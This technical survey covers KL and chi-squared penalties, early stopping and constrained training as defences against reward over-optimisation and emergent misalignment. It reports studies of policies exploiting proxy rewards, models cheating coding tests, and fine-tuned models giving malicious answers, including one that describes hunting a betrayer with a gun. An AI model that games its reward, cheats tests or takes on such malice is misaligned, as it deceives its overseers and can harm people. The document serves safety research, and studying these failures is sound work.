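Any reward model that scores texts of limited length has a highest possible score, so its scores cannot have a truly heavy tail. They can still look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, which is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were approximately Gaussian for Pythia on random strings and for Starling on Llama's texts, but the result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous.

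Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A model that gave this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The worked case gained far more reward per nat. However, the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a light-tailed reward does not strictly prove that the error has a light tail.

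Limiting the reward to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this creates a new error in some settings. For example, a trading agent would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond those limits.

Even a light-tailed error can lead to a poor outcome if it depends on the true value. In an example adapted from the paper, V is Gaussian with variance 1. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every true value, but the largest proxy rewards come from mediocre answers with large errors, and as β falls the policy produces mostly these. With β = 0.5, the average proxy reward reaches 8.5 and the average true value only 0.49, whereas an error-free reward would have raised the average true value to 2. Weakening the penalty further raises the average proxy reward without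 limit, but the average true value never rises above 1.

### Proxy reward and true reward in experiments

The standard measurements of reward over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and recorded the scores from both the proxies and the larger reward model.

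They used two optimisation methods: PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and best-of-n. Best-of-n draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000.

As the KL divergence grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward (the score from the large model) rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward:

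best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so optimisation against them could go further before the true reward fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

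Independent Gaussian errors cannot produce such a peak, because the true reward would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that the answers with the largest errors tend to have low true value.

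Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty with policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion weights, and found that the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as early stopping would. At the same distance, it gave a higher proxy reward but no better true reward, so the gap between the two widened. We would expect this from the formula for π\*, which gives the highest possible proxy reward for its KL divergence. With the penalty, training gains more proxy reward for the same movement, including reward that comes from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs, but they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

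The same rise and fall appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

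Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy should move, given the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model of the problem, where the rewards of different answers are independent Gaussians, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, additional KL divergence cannot raise this limit, so the KL budget should grow roughly with log(pM). Data bring slowly diminishing returns: squaring the number of comparisons raises the best possible gain by only about 41%.

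They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-weight reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward closely followed √(log M), which accounted for 99.2% of the variation with the smallest proxy and noise-free labels. Log M accounted for 99.0% in that case, and the researchers could statistically distinguish the two only with the larger proxies. The √(log M) law held both for best-of-n and for an approximation of π\*, which they computed by reweighting 8,192 answers per prompt. They did not train any policies, so they have not shown that a full reinforcement-learning run follows the same law.

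### A penalty that grows faster than KL

The weakness in the worked case is that KL charges for the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. The policy there made certain answers 100 million times more likely, and the logarithm turned this factor into 18. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the χ² divergence (chi-squared) instead, which charges for the square of the change:

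D = ½ E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²]

In the worked case, D is about 5,000 and the KL divergence is 0.0017. But the two are nearly equal for small changes in probability, so they can reasonably be compared at the same β. The table uses the earlier example of an exploit that the trusted model produces once in 1,000 answers and that earns a reward of 1. It also includes KL with the distributions reversed, KL(π₀‖π), often called forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the optimal policy under a forward KL penalty as π₀ multiplied by β/(c − r), where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

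| β | KL(π‖π₀) | Forward KL(π₀‖π) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 80% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 99% | 10% |

Forward KL penalises the policy mainly for dropping the trusted model's answers and only slightly for adopting a rare one, so at moderate β the policy takes up the exploit much sooner. With χ², the exploit's share grows only in proportion to 1/β. More generally, if rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β). Huang and colleagues show that adding a χ² term of the same strength reduces this maximum to about 1 + R/β.

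The χ² divergence also limits the damage from many heavy-tailed errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average proxy reward cannot rise by more than σ√(2D), where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the trusted model. This holds for any tail shape as long as σ is finite. In the worked case σ is infinite, so the bound gives no protection, but a slightly thinner tail, such as x⁻³, would make it finite.

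Huang and colleagues build the penalty into a direct alignment method called χPO, which replaces log(π/π₀) in direct preference optimisation with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). They prove that, with enough comparisons, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, meaning any policy whose answers are rarely much more likely than they are under the trusted model. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best penalised policy, that the rewards implied by the model stay within a limited range, and that human preferences follow a standard formula in which the odds of preferring one answer to another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards.

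The ideal β depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and according to the paper, it is unclear how to choose it from the data. A default choice is available but has a weaker guarantee. The penalty also holds back rare answers whether they are good or bad. With β = 0.1, an excellent answer that the trusted model gives once in 1,000 attempts could rise to at most 1.1%, the same limit as for the exploit.

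### Penalising the states a policy visits

Penalties on outputs can miss large differences in outcome when a model acts over many steps. A driving policy that turns the wheel slightly more than a trusted policy at each step may end up in a ditch, even if the trusted policy never does. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares the policies' occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions that each policy produces over time.

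"Correlated Proxies" (Laidlaw et al.) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations a trusted policy visits, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below the trusted policy's level. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true aim was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. The two go together in normal driving, but the correlation broke down when training optimised speed alone.

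Under this definition, a χ² penalty yields a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the trusted policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. By the same inequality as before, the new policy can raise the average error by at most √(2D), where D now compares occupancy measures. If the proxy reward rises by g, the true reward therefore rises by at least

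[g − √(1 − ρ²) √(2D)] / ρ

With ρ = 0.9 and 2D = 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of 0.40, but a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees nothing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). To set it exactly, a developer has to know how strongly the proxy correlates with a true reward that nobody can measure directly.

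Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and training on human feedback, using a separate network to estimate D. Penalties on occupancy gave higher true reward than penalties on actions in all four, and χ² was generally less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the distinction between situations and actions nearly disappears, because the text so far is the situation, and the choice of divergence matters more. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy, so switching from actions to occupancy does not solve the problem with heavy tails.

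### Collapse onto a few answers

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning, and researchers have usually blamed the training algorithm. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalised objective itself asks for this. By the formula for π\*, two answers y₁ and y₂ end up in the ratio

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

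With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low setting, a reward difference of only 0.01 makes the higher-scoring answer 22,000 times more likely relative to the other. If an exploit scores slightly higher than every honest answer, the policy will use it almost exclusively. Every answer provably keeps some probability, but that probability can be vanishingly small.

If two answers earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, however small β is. Many reasoning tasks give a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so correct answers that were rare in the trusted model remain rare compared with common ones. This is bad for variety but can protect against exploits. Suppose the trusted model solves a coding problem honestly 30% of the time and cheats the tests 0.1% of the time, with full reward for both. At the optimum,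 honest solutions still outnumber exploits by 300 to 1. If the model solves a harder problem honestly only 0.01% of the time and still cheats 0.1% of the time, there are ten exploits for every honest solution, and with a small β about 91% of the answers would be exploits. A KL penalty therefore gives the least protection on problems that the trusted model can hardly solve.

To restore variety, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the trusted model rarely gives, just enough to make them as likely as a common good answer. If the trusted model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and β is 0.1, the rarer one receives a bonus of 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11. In experiments with language models and a model that designs molecules, this increased variety without reducing quality. But the method identifies good answers by their proxy reward, so it would also give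 a bonus to the exploit in the coding example, removing the honest solutions' 300-to-1 advantage.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising average reward. On this view, the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully. The paper's method divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so developers can set the penalty just to keep the policy near the trusted model. On both accounts, a very weak KL penalty does not preserve variety.

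### KL terms in training for reasoning

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse*, most practical methods still include a KL term, either to keep the policy's choices varied or to preserve useful behaviour. Recent research on training for reasoning also uses it for several other purposes, and the choice of anchor depends on the purpose.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the term to prevent gaming of the majority vote. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses it to work out which words in a mathematical solution deserve credit. In its tests on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, KL(π‖π₀) worked better than forward KL, probably because forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful for mathematics. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked better, but its anchor is a modified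 version of the current policy, and its aim is to stop training from discarding unlikely words that might lead to new solutions.

*EMA Policy Gradient* anchors the policy to a moving average of its own recent versions. This kind of penalty limits how fast the policy changes, but because the anchor follows the policy, both can drift far from the trusted model over a long run. If the reward keeps favouring an exploit, the anchor only delays it, though the delay may still help in a short run. PPO has a built-in penalty on moving away from a recent version of the policy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty towards the initial model, but they could not explain why.

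## Early stopping

Early stopping relies on the fact that delaying an exploit is enough if training ends before the exploit appears. On a simple loss, stopping early has almost the same effect as a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, but this similarity does not hold when the loss has several basins.

### The link with a squared-norm penalty

Take a quadratic loss with a single minimum, and consider one direction in which the loss has curvature h and its minimum lies at w\*. The gradient in that direction is h(w − w\*), so each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh. After t steps, a run that started from zero has covered a share

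1 − (1 − ηh)^t

of the way to w\*. With a penalty (λ/2)w² and unlimited training time, the weight instead settles at h/(h + λ) of w\*. In flat directions the first share is close to ηth and the second close to h/λ, and these agree when

t = 1/(ηλ)

which is also the time scale on which weight decay acts. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the matching time is 200 steps:

| Curvature h | Share covered after 200 steps | Share with the penalty |
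|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Both methods fit the steep directions almost fully and the flat ones hardly at all. In directions of intermediate curvature, the stopped run fits more than the penalised run, by up to 30% at a curvature of about 0.09.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the penalty that would reproduce a stopped run exactly. It has a separate coefficient for each direction,

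h / [(1 − ηh)^(−t) − 1]

which after 200 steps is 0.0495 for h = 0.001, 0.015 for h = 0.1 and practically zero for h = 1. All these coefficients shrink as training continues. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this case, where theory supplies the right answer, to test a method for measuring the hidden penalties in a training procedure.

Ali and colleagues also proved that, in linear regression with infinitely small steps, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the penalised weights at the matching λ, whatever the inputs and the true weights. The error has two parts. The first comes from the distance that training has not yet covered, and is never larger for the stopped run because e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x). The second comes from fitting noise in the data, and grows with the square of the share of the distance covered. That share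 is at most 1.2985 times as large for the stopped run, so the second part is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large.

The gap narrows when both the stopping time and λ are the best possible. The stopped run's error is then between 1 and 1.22 times that of the penalised fit, averaged over true weights with no preferred direction. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the two errors differed by only 0.4%.

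Later results show larger differences in both directions. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove that stopped gradient descent is never worse than the penalty by more than a constant factor, whereas the penalty can be worse by a factor that grows with the number of examples, even at the best λ. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) describes a setting in which the best penalty comes close to the lowest achievable error, but the best stopping time reaches it only in degenerate cases. The two results are compatible because a constant factor allows a small but permanent disadvantage.

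All these comparisons assume a good stopping time. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that stopped gradient descent approaches the lowest possible error as the data grow, but only with an "oracle" stopping time, chosen using the true error. Developers can get a reasonable estimate of ordinary prediction error from held-out examples, but a suitable test for unwanted behaviour may not exist.

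### Stopping in the wrong basin

Early stopping also resembles the penalty for some losses that are not quadratic, but less closely. Wu and colleagues cite a result that, for every smooth convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the weights from early stopping and from the penalty differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so this result does not cover them.

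Early stopping does limit how far the weights can move. If the norm of the gradient never exceeds G, then t steps move the weights at most ηtG from where they started. With t = 1/(ηλ), this distance equals G/λ, the radius of the ball in which weight decay holds the weights. That ball is centred on zero, whereas early stopping keeps the weights in a ball around their starting point. In fine-tuning, early stopping is therefore more like an anchored penalty than ordinary weight decay.

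In the running example, a run that starts at 2.1 reaches 2.57 after 20 steps with η = 0.1. Stopping earlier leaves it between 2.1 and 2.57, still in the bad basin. Early stopping limits how far the run gets but does not remove the bad minimum at 3. The matching penalty, λ = 1/(0.1 × 20) = 0.5, would remove it and take every run to 0.83.

Early stopping can help if the run starts in the good region and training moves it towards the bad one, as with the single-minimum loss ½(w − 3)². From w = 1 with η = 0.1, the weight is 1.94 after six steps and 2.04 after seven. If behaviour turns bad at w = 2, a developer who stops after six steps has a good model, but anyone who trains it for one more step on the same data will push the weight past 2.

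How much of the wanted skill the model can learn before that point depends on the curvature of the loss in the directions that carry the skill. Suppose the skill lies in a direction with curvature 1 and the unwanted behaviour in a direction with curvature 0.05. After 40 steps, the model has acquired 99% of the skill and only 18% of the unwanted behaviour. If the curvatures were swapped, stopping at the same point would leave the model with nearly all of the unwanted behaviour and little of the skill. Whether early stopping works against emergent misalignment therefore depends on whether the model learns the skill first, which only experiments can show.

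### Stopping before misalignment appears

The largest such experiment so far supports early stopping. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on insecure code. Because any fine-tuning can make a model slightly less aligned, they also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on secure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than the secure-code copy. They trained the open models using LoRA with rank 32 for one pass over 5,400 examples, which took 43 steps.

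To measure alignment, the researchers wrote 240 sentence openings on subjects such as deception, violence and self-preservation. Each model completed every opening three times, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

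GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both of the random seeds that the researchers tried. Three others did so with one seed, and the remaining seven showed no effect, though one of these had results for a single seed. This gives seven affected runs among the open models. For each, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not yet significantly worse than the secure one, and measured how much of the final skill at writing insecure code the model already had:

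| Run | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of skill |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, the safe checkpoint had at least 90% of the skill, and the average over all seven was 93%. The skill here is harmful, but it stands in for whatever narrow task a developer wants to teach. This evidence suggests that the models learned the task before they became broadly misaligned, and early stopping depends on that order.

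OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give customers intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The gap between the insecure and secure copies shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of the skill. On a quadratic loss with small steps, only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps matters, so this resembles stopping after 3% of the training. The model still learned nearly the whole task, which suggests that the default rate was far higher than the task required. The researchers tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

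### What counted as safe

Schreiber and Goldstein chose the safe checkpoints after training had finished, working backwards from the last one. To do the same, a developer has to run an alignment benchmark on many checkpoints and train a second model on a harmless version of the data, which often won't exist for customers' data. The developer also cannot just copy the right step from an earlier run, because it can change with the seed. With Qwen3-235B, changing the seed moved it from step 24 to step 12.

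"Safe" also means only that p ≥ 0.05, so that chance alone could plausibly explain the difference. A misaligned model can therefore pass if the measurement is noisy. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended 1.34 points below its secure copy but counted as unaffected because p was 0.205, while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a smaller gap of 1.02 points. Since the procedure picks the latest checkpoint that passes, it tends to pick one where misalignment may already have begun.

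The results also depend on the benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, 13 runs got significantly worse, compared with seven on the alignment benchmark. Stopping early avoided the decline in 11 of the 13 while keeping 99% of the skill on average. In the other two, truthfulness declined before the model had learned much of the task. One of these was the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table, which was safe until step 36 by the alignment benchmark but only until step 3 by TruthfulQA. At step 3 it had learned 5.9% of the task.

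Finally, a model that behaves well on ordinary questions may misbehave when a prompt encourages it to. The researchers gave two early-stopped models various system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), some of which told the model to be malicious or evil. They counted completions that scored 3 or less as misaligned. With the "evil" prompt, 45% of DeepSeek-V3.1's completions were misaligned after early stopping, compared with 36% after training on secure code and 74% after full training on insecure code. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the damage in this model.

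In Qwen3-235B, by contrast, the early-stopped model gave 43 to 48% misaligned completions across the malicious, evil and insecure-code prompts, much closer to the fully trained model (52 to 53%) than to the secure one (21 to 27%). Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that early stopping only suppressed the expression of misalignment in this model. The model had evidently learned much of the unwanted behaviour by the time training stopped, but the benchmark had failed to show it.

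### Earlier onset on other data

Learning most of the task before becoming misaligned may be specific to models trained on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly misaligned, and much sooner than on insecure code. The last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, when the training loss had completed 39% of its fall on average. No model had a safe checkpoint at 90% of the fall, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had none at any point.

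Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the training data and the benchmark, since bad medical advice is already about harming people. Some of the measured misalignment may therefore be the behaviour the models were trained on. Results were better on TruthfulQA, which overlaps less with the training data. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and for four of those seven, a checkpoint with at least 90% of the fall in loss was still safe.

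Smaller models are also at risk, as the medical results and earlier work show, even though no model below 200 billion weights became misaligned with both seeds in the insecure-code experiments. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment in all nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models it tested, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, after training on each of three datasets of harmful advice. Even a Llama model with one billion weights gave up to 9% misaligned answers, while 95% of its answers were coherent. These rates are not directly comparable, because they were not reduced by the rate of misaligned answers from a model trained on harmless data. But such a correction is unlikely to explain away the 36% that a 14-billion-weight Qwen model reached after a single pass with full fine-tuning.

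"Overtrained" is therefore a poor description of emergent misalignment in general. Zhang and colleagues studied what shapes emergent misalignment and found that it generally grew as the training loss fell. When misalignment grows with learning, stopping earlier trades learning for safety, as does raising the coefficient of a KL penalty.

Misalignment can also begin abruptly. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* mentions a phase transition during the training of its rank-1 additions, a short stretch in which the model switches from aligned to misaligned. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the insecure and secure copies stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. A developer who saves few checkpoints might have one from well before such a change and the next from well after it.

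### Warning signals

Developers could stop training in time if they had a signal that appears before the misalignment. In the workshop study *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) propose hallucination, the tendency to make up facts, as that signal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical and mathematical answers, each in normal, mildly wrong and strongly wrong versions, and tested a checkpoint every two steps. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for malice.

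On the wrong medical data, hallucination rose sharply from step 2, and malice followed at steps 14 to 16, after only 3 to 4% of the training. By step 20, malice had reached 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. Park and colleagues report that hallucination led malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints. At two steps per checkpoint, that would be 36 to 44 steps, which is hard to reconcile with onsets about 13 steps apart. Either way, the warning is short, and the researchers did not test whether stopping training when hallucination rose would have kept the model aligned.

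Early stopping also risks false alarms. On the mathematical data, hallucination rose above 60 while malice stayed near zero, so a developer who stopped at the first sign of hallucination would have reacted to a false alarm. Wrong answers teach a model to state falsehoods, so a rise in hallucination may show only that the model has begun to learn its training data.

Other proposed signals come from the weights themselves, which are cheaper to monitor because they require no test questions. One method compares the weights at step t with those five steps earlier and five steps later, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

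cos(w_{t−5} − w_t, w_{t+5} − w_t)

The value is −1 if training moves in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself, so a spike marks a sudden change of direction. *An Emergent Mirage* measured this while training a rank-1 addition to Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. It found a spike at about step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases, and concluded that such signals do not consistently track misaligned behaviour. A spike also doesn't show whether the new direction is a bad one.

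A signal can instead look for a particular direction. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a 2025 study by Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger which did this with a direction in parameter space associated with misalignment. If v is that direction and Δw is the change in the weights since fine-tuning began, the signal is

(Δw · v) / (‖Δw‖ ‖v‖)

and a rising value indicates that training is moving the model towards misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this can detect emergent misalignment during training without any test of behaviour, though the evidence so far comes only from models with seven billion weights. The developer also has to know v beforehand, so a kind of misalignment that moves the weights in some other direction could go unnoticed.

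### A stopping rule for proxy rewards

When a policy over-optimises a proxy reward, the true reward rises and then falls, so the best point to stop is the peak. Finding the peak directly requires measuring the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that needs only the proxy reward and an upper limit on how wrong it is.

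They write a policy's occupancy measure as a vector m and the rewards for each situation and action as a vector R, so that the policy's total expected reward is m · R. Each reward function then has a direction, and they measure the error of the proxy R₁ by its angle to the true reward R₀. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Training first moves straight in the direction of the proxy, and the true reward rises too if the angle is less than 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it bends to follow that face. The proxy reward still rises, but more slowly, and the true reward may start to fall.

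Suppose that the path now makes an angle φ with the direction of the proxy. Moving one unit along it raises the proxy reward by ‖R₁‖ cos φ. If the true reward's direction is at most θ away from the proxy's, the path could make an angle of up to φ + θ with it. The true reward is certain to rise only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. Training should therefore stop as soon as

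(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < ‖R₁‖ sin θ

where ‖R₁‖ counts only the part of the proxy that a policy can influence. With θ = 30 degrees, the rule ends training when the gain per unit of movement drops below half of its maximum.

If the gain per unit of movement never increases along the path, the rule selects the policy on that path with the highest guaranteed true reward, which is the lowest value the policy could have under any true reward within θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit increases at some point, the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents true reward from falling.

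Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent has to reach a goal. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and the rule always prevented this. But it also lost an average of 10 to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops training when any one of the possible true rewards would begin to fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise. In the other 80.7% of experiments, the true reward would not have fallen anyway, so stopping early could only reduce it or make no difference.

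The guarantee also no longer holds if the real angle θ is larger than the developer assumed, and the policy can then in the worst case do as badly as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the amount of data behind a learned proxy. The rule is harder to apply to a language model, because the occupancy measure has an entry for every possible text, so the developer could only estimate distances between policies from samples. The rule suits cases in which a fall in true reward would be very harmful and a mediocre policy is acceptable.

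### Improvement that comes late

Stopping early also loses any good behaviour the model would have learned later. In the grokking experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a developer who stopped after a million steps would have missed the jump to generalisation. On a quadratic loss, stopping early also leaves any useful skills in the flat directions unlearned.

A developer can avoid this loss by letting the run continue and choosing among the saved checkpoints afterwards. That takes more computation, and it helps only if the developer's tests can distinguish late improvement from late misalignment.

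## Hard constraints

With a hard constraint, R(w) ≤ c, the developer sets the acceptable limit before training. The limit can apply to the size of the weights, the distance from a trusted model or a measured rate of bad answers. With penalties or early stopping, the developer instead chooses the strength of the penalty or the stopping time, and finds out afterwards how much unwanted behaviour remains.

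### Projection and multipliers

Projection enforces the limit after every step. The program takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint:

w ← Π(w − η∇L(w))

The operation Π is simple for a limit on the norm, ‖w‖ ≤ c. If the norm exceeds c, Π multiplies all the weights by c/‖w‖. But there is no practical way to compute the nearest acceptable weights when the limit is on behaviour, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers.

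The usual alternative is a Lagrange multiplier μ, a penalty coefficient that changes during training:

μ ← max(0, μ + η_μ[R(w) − c])

w ← w − η[∇L(w) + μ∇R(w)]

The multiplier μ grows while R(w) is above the limit and shrinks towards zero while it is below. If the multiplier's step size η_μ is zero, μ never changes, and the method is an ordinary penalty.

In the running example, a run that starts at 2.2 normally ends at the bad solution, 3. With projection and the limit w ≤ 2, the first step takes the weight to 2.22 and the projection returns it to 2, the top of the ridge. The gradient is zero there, but any downward nudge sends the run to 1, while the projection cancels upward nudges. With a multiplier μ that starts at zero, and η = η_μ = 0.1, the weight first rises to 2.31 and drops below 2 only at step 23, when μ has reached 0.55. The run then continues to 1, and μ falls back to zero.

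The limit w ≤ 2.5 also excludes the bad minimum, but it doesn't help. With projection, w rises from 2.2 to 2.5 in 11 steps and stays there, because the loss still slopes down towards 3. That point is still in the bad basin, and its training loss of 0.14 is higher than at either minimum. A constraint can exclude only what its author can specify, and setting a useful limit here requires knowing where the ridge is.

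### The case against fixed coefficients

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should not use a penalty with a fixed coefficient for a non-negotiable requirement. They give three reasons.

*A fixed coefficient may be unable to reach the right solution.* In a convex problem, some coefficient normally gives the same answer as the constraint, but in other problems there may be none that does. Their example is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.5, the best permitted point is x = 0.52, where the objective is 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x, which is concave over the whole interval, so its lowest point is always at one end. For c below 1 the answer is π/2, which violates the limit. For c above 1 it is 0, where sin x is well below the limit but the objective rises to 1, so no coefficient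 gives 0.52. More generally, on a plot of the best achievable objective against R, a fixed coefficient can reach only the points on the curve's convex envelope.

*Coefficients are hard to tune*, because a coefficient sets only the strength of the penalty, and where the weights settle also depends on the rest of the loss. With the single-minimum loss ½(w − 3)², the anchored penalty with λ = 1 held the weight at 2, as the constraint w ≤ 2 would. If the developer doubles the training loss, say by summing over twice as many examples, the penalised run settles at 2.33, while the constrained run still ends at 2.

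Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then used a multiplier, with the same 20 values as its step size η_μ, and 15 of them brought the average to the target. The accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the penalised run closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a suitable coefficient, but each attempt takes a full training run. In another experiment, it took seven runs to find a network with half of its weights removed. Updating the multiplier made a single run only about 2 to 5% longer.

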